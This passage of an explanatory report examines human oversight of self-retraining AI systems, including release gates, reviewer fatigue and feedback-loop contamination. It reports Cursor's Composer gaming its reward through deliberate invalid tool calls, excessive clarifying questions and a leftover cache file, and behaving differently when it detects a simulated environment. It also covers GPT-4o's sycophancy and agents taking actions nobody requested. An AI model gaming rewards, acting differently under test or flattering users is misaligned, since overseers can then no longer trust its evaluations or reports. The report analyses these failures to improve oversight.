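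More test data can make up for much of the strictness. By a standard approximation, the hundredth test in this example needs four to five times as many cases as an ordinary 5% test to have the same chance of approving a good candidate. That is feasible for a firm that receives thousands of labels a day, but not for a hospital with 500 labelled patients.

If a firm must reuse its test data, it can limit what the results reveal. Feng, Pennello and colleagues report only a pass or a fail. Even so, 15 attempts can lead to 32,767 possible tests, and dividing the allowance equally among them makes each test extremely strict. The researchers instead carry the allowance from each approved candidate over to later tests, and ask the developer to describe the planned updates in advance. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 attempts, equal division approved two updates on average and reached an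 AUC of 0.75, while the best new method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80.

Fresh test data avoid the problem, and some systems can generate them. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers AI systems that run statistical analyses and may propose changes to themselves. A simulator produces new datasets that contain no real effect, so any effect that a proposed version reports is an error. The method sets a limit on the risk of ever releasing a version whose error rate is too high, and the limit holds however many updates the system proposes. The bank has no such simulator, but it receives newly confirmed frauds every week and can reserve some of them for testing.

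A firm can also cap the total change in a model's behaviour. In Usama and Qadir's method, the developer declares before training which inputs the update should affect. The gate then compares the candidate's answers with the current model's on other inputs, which requires no labels, and passes the candidate only if the share that changed is within a limit, such as 5%. These limits add up, so after four such updates, at most 20% of answers can differ from the original model's on inputs that none of the updates was meant to affect. A firm that considers 20% too much can stop updating at that point and call for a review.

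Ordinary updates to language models rarely met the 5% limit. They met it when training also taught the retrained model to reproduce the current model's answers on unlabelled questions, although this sometimes reduced the intended improvement. The method works for multiple-choice answers and similar decisions but not for open conversation, where processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies.

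### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI agents, runs one of the fastest retraining loops that any firm has described in public. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how the company updates its coding model Composer from its users' behaviour. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. One cycle takes about five hours:

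1. Collect billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current model.
2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Adjust the model's weights.
4. Run the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering.
5. Release the new version if the tests show no significant regression.

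The post mentions no human approval of individual versions. Composer 1.5 improved in A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post does not give sample sizes, margins of error, or the number of updates that produced these gains.

If Cursor released a version every five hours all year, it would run its gate about 1,750 times. "No significant regression" sounds like the second of the three rules, which passes a candidate unless the data show harm, though the post doesn't describe the statistics. Overfitting to the tests is less of a danger than in the simulation with 50 attempts, because the rewards come from users, not the benchmark.

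Composer learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding every training example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Engineers then changed the training to treat invalid calls as bad examples.

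The second was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and rewrote the reward.

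An approval gate that compares each version only with the last can miss such a trend, since the fall between two versions may be small. One of the three success measures might have improved, because when a model avoids risky edits, a larger share of its remaining edits survive. Cursor found the problem through monitoring because it also tracked how often the model made edits. Retraining on the same reward would not have fixed the problem, because the reward caused it. People had to decide how often a good assistant should ask questions, then change the reward to match.

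Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulation, and that each attempt works like a bug report. They say the reward must capture what users want, but it didn't in either of their examples.

Good results in tests before release may also not carry over to real use if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one.

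Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports more elaborate cheating during training on artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to rebuild a deleted function and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this using AI agents that monitor the training. Software can therefore detect some of this behavior, but Cursor's staff still have to judge whether a clever solution counts as cheating.

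### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows that people can also make the wrong decision. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

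OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved retrained models. Each candidate went through automatic tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and through safety tests that could block a release. Experienced staff then talked with it, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. The safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style.

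OpenAI had to choose between its measurements and these impressions. It released the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test could favour sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The update had added a reward that encouraged the same behaviour, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, and the harm may have come from the combination.

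The release was complete on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI announced several changes to its approval process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.
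- Expert testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates may go first to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

This is a single case, which OpenAI chose because it went wrong. The company doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such impressions are. In this case, testers noticed something that every measurement had missed, but their judgement made no difference because they had no power to stop the release.

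### When a person should sign

The rule for calling a person, pL > C, also applies to approvals, where p is the probability that a candidate is bad despite passing the tests. A reviewer notices a bad candidate only with probability q, so requiring a sign-off is worthwhile when pqL > C.

Suppose a bad model costs the hypothetical bank $4,000 a day and goes unnoticed for five days, for a total loss of $20,000. A review costs $500 and finds 30% of the faults that the tests miss. If 2% of routine candidates are bad, a review prevents an average loss of $120, which is less than it costs. If a candidate has learned from a new data source and has a 20% chance of being faulty, a review prevents an average loss of $1,200, which is more than it costs. The figures are invented, but they show why one rule for all releases either wastes attention on routine candidates or loses money by skipping worthwhile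 reviews.

Four properties of an update argue for a signature.

**It is hard to reverse.** OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not undo a decision a user had made on the model's advice. A rollback would not undo a missed diagnosis either. L is larger when more of the damage remains after a rollback.

A small fault in a retrained model becomes a large one when the model reaches 500 million users at once. A canary release, which gives the model to a small group first, can sometimes replace human sign-off, but only for faults that show up quickly in that group's measurements, and sycophancy did not.

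Feedback on a retrained model can be slow. If a bank retrains its fraud model every week and frauds take 30 days to confirm, it will have released four more models before it can judge the first. If the first has a fault, the later ones may have inherited it, and the bank may have to go back five versions. Users of the code editor Cursor, by contrast, respond within an hour.

**The objective or the data source has changed.** This raises p and makes the tests less informative, since they may measure the old objective or share the new fault. OpenAI made such a change when it added a thumbs-up reward. A sudden, unexplained jump in an input score should also count as one.

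Nobody could carefully review a new coding model every five hours, and most versions differ from the last only in having learned from newer sessions. People can instead approve the reward, data sources, tests and tolerances that the versions share. Routine retrains within those limits can be released once they pass the tests, while any change to the limits needs a person's approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest a full review every couple of years, which is far too late for a loop that could produce about 3,500 versions in that time. A review after a set number of releases, or whenever total change reaches its cap, would work better.

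## Whether the person who is warned can act

The rule for sign-offs, pqL > C, includes q, the probability that a reviewer notices a real problem. The value of calling an engineer about a fault also depends on q, because a warning prevents nothing if she can't find the fault or has no power to stop it. Whether she can do both depends largely on how the firm has designed her job.

### What automation leaves for people

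*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation makes the human operator's job harder. It covers industrial plants and aircraft, where machines handle normal operation and the operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they know how to, which leaves the operator with the remaining tasks, often the hardest ones, as well as the job of watching the automation.

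Operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but after a long time only monitoring it, they may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. Yet operators take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too, and people acquire it mainly by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same things. A team whose models retrain themselves could have this problem. An engineer who used to fit the models by hand may know which tables tend to break, but a newcomer who has seen only the dashboard won't.

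Someone who takes over also has to work out what is happening. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in by an alarm has no such time to prepare. The engineer at the invented bank who took Saturday's call first had to reconstruct a week in which the system had retrained, released a new model and rolled it back.

Having operators watch constantly doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, but then somebody must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they are attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

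Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. This applies especially well to systems that retrain themselves. The bank's candidate model hid a fault by learning to work without average spending. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A retraining system could come closer to this by reporting how often it has corrected itself, even when every correction seemed to work.

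Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and did not test the argument as a whole. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Taking over from a machine, and trusting it too much

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people perform when automation fails. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge, and then had to manage without it. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of control people had while the program was working strongly affected how well they understood the situation. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

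This seems to favour partial automation, which keeps people involved. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, more automation is expected to improve results and reduce workload while everything functions, but a medium degree is expected to leave people better able to take over. Few studies had tested this systematically when the paper appeared, and their results were mixed.

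People can also fail while the automation is running, by trusting it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. People may follow wrong advice, as when the bank's engineer let the candidate through because its score was better, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

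How often people accept an AI system's mistakes varies. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

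Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had a reason to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs.

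### People who supervise AI agents

Most recent data come from AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many agents ask for permission before they act. These requests arrive far more often than warnings about a bank's fraud model, so the data show how repetition affects reviewers.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about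 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start, which would make fatigue look worse than it is. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most requests with an automatic check. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

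Users are much more critical of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, 39% of which they reject, than of its routine commands. A rejection may mean only that the user wanted something else, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional question about something they care about than to a stream of routine requests.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how people miss errors by having 36 participants each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the standard checks. Of the 71 such defects with usable results, participants fixed 28 and missed 43. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

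The table shows how far participants got.

| Step | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects in other ways. The largest loss came between the first two steps, because many people only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, since the balance should then be zero.

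Programming skill helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor needs to know the work itself and doesn't learn it by supervising.

Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about how fast alertness fades.

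Fewer requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones (96 of 238), and they spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the unrequested actions may have seemed helpful, and nearly everyone approved a call to the airport, but the figure is still 32% without that call.

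Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. This cut the number of requests for approval from 18 to about 11, but the group approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about. A firm whose system asks a person in every doubtful case may likewise only be postponing decisions that someone will then have eight seconds to make.

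Many users give up on approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make the consequences clear, with some reports having both problems. Incident reports leave out the cases where review worked, so they can't show how often it fails.

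People who stop approving each of an agent's actions may still supervise it. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving actions in advance (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary (being "on the loop").

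### The dispute over human review

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that human review fails under repetition, as reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Brandwine compared reviewers to emergency room nurses. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones becomes less disciplined and eventually misses a real emergency, a pattern known as alarm fatigue. Brandwine said reviewers of AI agents do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

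Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, and logs record the person it acts for. Whoever deployed the agent is responsible for an outage it causes, even if nobody approved the step that caused it. Amazon also limits what each agent can do. Accountability gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it doesn't detect a fault in time to prevent the damage.

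Three months earlier, Amazon had begun requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder. The rule followed four serious incidents on its retail website in one week, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon said that only one of them directly involved AI tools, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A person was therefore already in the loop but trusted the agent. The new rule added a second, more experienced person who had not asked for the advice.

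In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that review often fails but blame its design. Developers measure agents by speed and completed tasks, then expect users to follow long records of an agent's work and judge each step. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to give the reviewer's needs the same weight as the agent's abilities. They propose fewer and better-timed decisions, breaks, training, and regular work without AI.

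They also describe a danger for systems that learn from approvals. A tired reviewer approves summaries that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer counts these approvals as successes in training, the next model may produce more such summaries, making careful review even less likely. They present this as a possibility and did not measure it.

Brandwine's objection is strongest against frequent, similar approvals, where the tests with planted commands support it. It applies less to an engineer who gets one well-explained warning a week. Mitchell and colleagues are right that the failure of a badly designed review doesn't show that all review is useless. But they did not test their proposals together, so it is unclear how much better a well-designed review would do.

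### How much review 40 models need

Suppose a firm has 40 models like the one with hourly checks, each with 3.4 false alarms a week. If an engineer needs 30 minutes to investigate an alarm, the false ones take about 67 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs. The same checks produce about six real alarms.

Alarms also arrive at night and at weekends, one every 72 minutes on average. If one engineer is on duty at all times, she is busy with an alarm 42% of the time, so a new one would often have to wait. If all 40 models read the same broken table, they could raise 40 alarms in one night, which would take 20 hours to investigate separately. The software should combine alarms that have a common source.

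A firm with only 20 hours a week for this work would have to cut each investigation to about eight and a half minutes, which would probably lower q. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time includes the repair, and investigating a model is a different task, so these averages don't show how long it takes to investigate an alarm.

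A lower q also raises the loss a call must avert to pay for itself. The earlier figure of $4,400 assumed that the engineer finds every real fault. If she finds half of them, the loss has to be $8,800. If she finds only 5%, as the testers did after 50 requests, it has to be about $88,000.

The firm can reduce the load by running a second automatic test before it calls anyone. With the $10 test described earlier, engineers would receive about nine alarms a week, six of them real, if the two tests make independent errors. Investigating them would take under five hours. The firm would spend about $1,400 a week on tests and save about $26,000 on reviews.

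The number of cases people must review also depends on how well a system picks out its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 tasks a week, that is a difference of 96 reviews.

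*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. Under this scheme, a firm tracks how long requests have been waiting and pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers when the load is too high. A firm with self-retraining models could also pause optional retraining at that point.

A limit on how many requests reach a reviewer would also help against attackers, who could hide a harmful request in a flood of harmless ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires and found that dangerous actions got through more often when the reviewer was sent every action than when the reviewer was sent only some. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and the simulation can't show where the best limit lies for real people.

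### Designing the warning and the job

A warning in a shared channel may go unanswered because everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with it. One named person should therefore be responsible at any given time, with a second who receives the warning if the first doesn't respond. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, observes that many companies give the role to an existing employee. That can work if the person knows the model and has time for the role.

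The bank's alert for low precision would have been more useful if it had included the jump in the input score, the retraining that followed, and a few recent payments with their spending values. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends showing what an action will do and whether it can be undone.

*Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, and others in which explanations made them rely on it less because the answer was easy to check. A warning should therefore include records that the engineer can check herself, as well as the system's diagnosis.

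Experiments also support asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation. An engineer could look at the data and write down a likely cause, then read the system's diagnosis. This takes longer. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Deciding first therefore suits major releases better than hourly alarms.

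Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a fault does damage. If stopping is simple and inexpensive, the system should stop automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person can work out what to do. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the possible damage is unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

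Halting retraining and new releases does the bank little harm, so the system could halt both as soon as it sends a warning and keep them halted until somebody answers. Payments can't stop while an engineer wakes up, so the current model would have to keep running, perhaps with stricter rules for large amounts. The Drift2Act controller uses a safe default when it hands cases over because it lacks labels, though its tests involved no human reviewers.

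**Authority to stop.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers be able to pause a workflow, remove an agent's access and roll back its actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that using this power must not harm a reviewer's career, as it could if the firm judged reviewers by how many cases they clear. Mitchell and colleagues would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing it. These proposals are sensible, but the works report no trials of them. OpenAI's testers lacked the authority to stop the GPT-4o update.

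A firm can estimate q by planting known faults in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester. A firm that plants three cases a week has 30 after ten weeks, enough to measure a catch rate of 50% with a standard error of about nine percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed cases could trigger a break, a change of task or more training.

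Telling reviewers what they missed may also help them improve. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks more often led them to the defect. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so part of the gain may have come from practice.

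Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A firm can reduce this risk by planting faults only in copies of the data and telling the reviewer afterwards which cases were tests.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Training should teach general strategies for finding faults, because nobody can rehearse every fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests reserving a share of decisions for people, and adds that these decisions can serve as training data.

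At the bank, an engineer could fit and check one model a month by hand, and the team could replay old incidents with the cause hidden. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris supports the idea indirectly, since people who had more control understood the situation better, but it did not test monthly practice. Bainbridge thought that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene. An engineer who gets two real alarms a year instead of six a week has to learn from something other than alarms.

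## What goes wrong when nobody is watching

An engineer who relies on warnings can act on a fault only if it triggers a warning and leaves her enough time. Some faults corrupt the records that the monitor uses, so no warning comes. Others spread through a network or a stock market within minutes.

### Correct warnings that look wrong

Suppose a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to die, and doctors act on the warning and save her. The record now shows a patient with dangerous signs who survived. At the next retraining she counts as a false alarm, and the model learns to treat her signs as less dangerous than they are.

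Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from two hospital systems. Their main test used a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care:

1. Divide the records into ten periods of equal length and train a model on the first.
2. Apply the model to the next period. For a chosen share of its correct warnings, change the recorded outcome from death to survival.
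3. Retrain on the changed records, set the alarm threshold so that the model catches 90% of deaths, and measure its performance.
4. Repeat, and keep all the earlier changes.

After the first retraining, specificity was 0.27 even when only one correct warning in 20 saved a life, compared with 0.44 for a model that had no effect on care. Among 1,000 survivors, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, and to 0.41 when half the correct warnings saved a life. For the version published in 2023, ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

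The saved patients may not account for the whole loss, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died when staff paid them less attention. In a unit where 100 of 1,000 patients would die, the model would save four or five, but about four others would die from neglect. These neglected patients look healthy in the data, so catching 90% of all deaths requires a much lower alarm threshold. The comparison model didn't affect care, so it presumably caused no neglect.

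This kind of contamination can also trigger the retraining that makes it worse. If 40% of a model's warnings are correct and doctors save a quarter of those patients, the recorded precision is 30%, because the saved patients are counted as false alarms. Under the invented bank's boundary, the system would then treat a model that works well as a failing one.

Never retraining a model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model's effects also change the data used to train other models. In a second test, the hospital was already using a model that predicted kidney injury when it built a new one to predict death. The new model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented the injury, 185 of those patients survived instead, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

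Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. One left out patients whose care a warning had changed, and the other gave the model an extra input that marked these patients. Neither fully restored performance, and both require a record of which warnings staff acted on. The researchers want hospitals to start keeping such records immediately.

### Mistakes that become training data

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a model wrongly rates a patient as terminally ill and doctors stop trying to cure him, he may die, and the prediction will be recorded as correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They trained models on intensive-care records from 1996 to 1998, updated them every year until 2019, and relabelled every false alarm as a death. This is a worst case, in which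 every decision follows the model and nobody corrects its errors.

The damage depended heavily on the alarm threshold. The threshold with the best initial F1 score gave false alarms for 19% of survivors. In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 real deaths, that would add 171 false deaths to the records, so 63% of the recorded deaths would be wrong. A more cautious threshold, with false alarms for 9% of survivors, would add 81. This threshold had a slightly lower F1 score at first but produced a better model on average after 2002.

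Here the labels agree with the model's mistakes, so its measured accuracy can stay level or even rise while its real accuracy falls. A threshold on measured accuracy might therefore never trigger, whereas it would trigger too easily under the contamination that Vaid and colleagues studied.

When the researchers kept the original training data, the frequency of updates made no significant difference, but when they used a sliding window of recent cases, more frequent updates did more damage. The usual treatment for drift is to drop old cases, which may remove the only ones that the model has not influenced.

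Having people correct half of a model's false alarms helped more than starting with half as many. A model that started with false alarms for 20% of survivors, with people correcting a random half of those alarms, deteriorated considerably less than an uncorrected model that started with 10%. Moving the threshold removes only borderline mistakes, while random correction also removes some that the model makes with confidence.

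A hospital could reduce both kinds of contamination by requiring a person's approval to retrain when the model may have influenced more than a set share of the new labels. Adam and colleagues suggest estimating how much the model influences clinicians by asking for their opinions before and after they see its prediction, for a random sample of patients.

### How large the effect is in practice

Evidence from a working hospital model is milder. CHARTwatch predicts which patients on medical wards will deteriorate, and St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used it since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patient charts, and found that clinicians disagreed with 34. The study then simulated retraining. In the simulated setting closest to what had been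 observed, about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome.

According to one estimate, contamination would lower CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but such losses add up over repeated retraining. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, AUC fell by 9.5% after the first retraining, even though only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death.

Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to retrain without patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate. This removes patients whom the alert saved, but it also removes the false alarms, which are the most useful cases for retraining.

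On the theoretical side, Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a model can keep learning from data it has influenced. Let s be the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, β the effect of a prediction on the outcome, and δ a penalty on large predictions, which the engineer chooses. Each retraining with unlimited data then turns the prediction f into

f_new = (s + βf) / (1 + δ)

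If the absolute value of β, the strength of the model's effect on its data, is less than 1 + δ, repeated retraining settles at s / (1 + δ − β). A large enough penalty δ therefore makes retraining stable, however strong that effect is.

A stable model can still rank patients badly, because warnings help some more than others. Suppose patients of type A have a 50% risk of death without a warning, and each point of predicted risk leads staff to lower the real risk by 0.8 points (β = −0.8). A model without a penalty first predicts 50%, and staff cut deaths to 10%. The retrained model predicts 10%, staff do less, and 42% die. The swings shrink with each retraining until the prediction settles at 28%. Patients of type B have a 30% risk that nothing can change, so the model ranks them above type A patients, whom a warning could save.

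With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 18% for type A and 15% for type B. They are in the right order again, but both are far below the risk without a warning, so someone would have to reset the alarm threshold.

### A bad file every five minutes

Cloudflare runs a network that many websites use to deliver their pages and block attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request it considers. Software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so the model can respond to new kinds of attack. This changes the model's inputs without retraining it, but a bad file spreads as a badly retrained model would.

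On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare staff changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file did not specify which part of the database to read, and after the change it returned many features twice. The file normally had about 60 features and now had more than 200. To save memory, the software on Cloudflare's machines allowed at most 200, and when it met a longer file it crashed. Visitors to many websites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published this timeline on the same day:

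| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Staff begin the permissions change |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating, and at first suspect a storage service |
| 13:05 | A bypass for two services reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Engineers concentrate on restoring an earlier version of the file |
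| 14:24 | They stop the automatic creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Between the first errors and the stop at 14:24, the software had time to rebuild the file about 35 times.

The engineers were slow to find the cause partly because the network kept recovering. Staff were introducing the permissions change gradually, so only some of the database's machines had it. Each rebuild produced a good or a bad file depending on which machine ran the query. The network recovered when it received a good file and failed again at the next bad one. An internal fault rarely comes and goes like this, but an attack in waves does, and Cloudflare had recently seen several very large ones. The company's status page, which runs on outside systems, failed at the same time by coincidence. Once every machine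 had the change, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

The timing of the errors suggested a scheduled process rather than an attack. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by a firm that measures internet services from outside, describes how the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. If an attacker had started and stopped at random, the chance of five changes in a row falling within the first minute of a five-minute cycle would be one in 3,125. A program that compared the errors with a log of recent automatic changes might have pointed to the file within half an hour.

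Cloudflare already had a limit of 200 features, but exceeding it caused a crash. Rejecting the long file and keeping the previous one would have prevented most of the outage. An automated check for duplicate features, or for a file that suddenly triples in size, could also have stopped the file before it left the database.

Preventing the crash would not have been enough. Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors. This is closer to what happened at the invented bank, where the system kept running on wrong numbers.

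A canary release would have worked well here because the crash was immediate, so one minute on a few machines would have exposed each bad file. Automatic rollback would have needed more care. If half the files are bad, a system that resumes distribution after one good file will soon send out another bad one. Even three good files in a row occur by chance one time in eight. A person should therefore decide when to resume after such a rollback.

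Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users, and add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network.

### Ninety-seven unread messages

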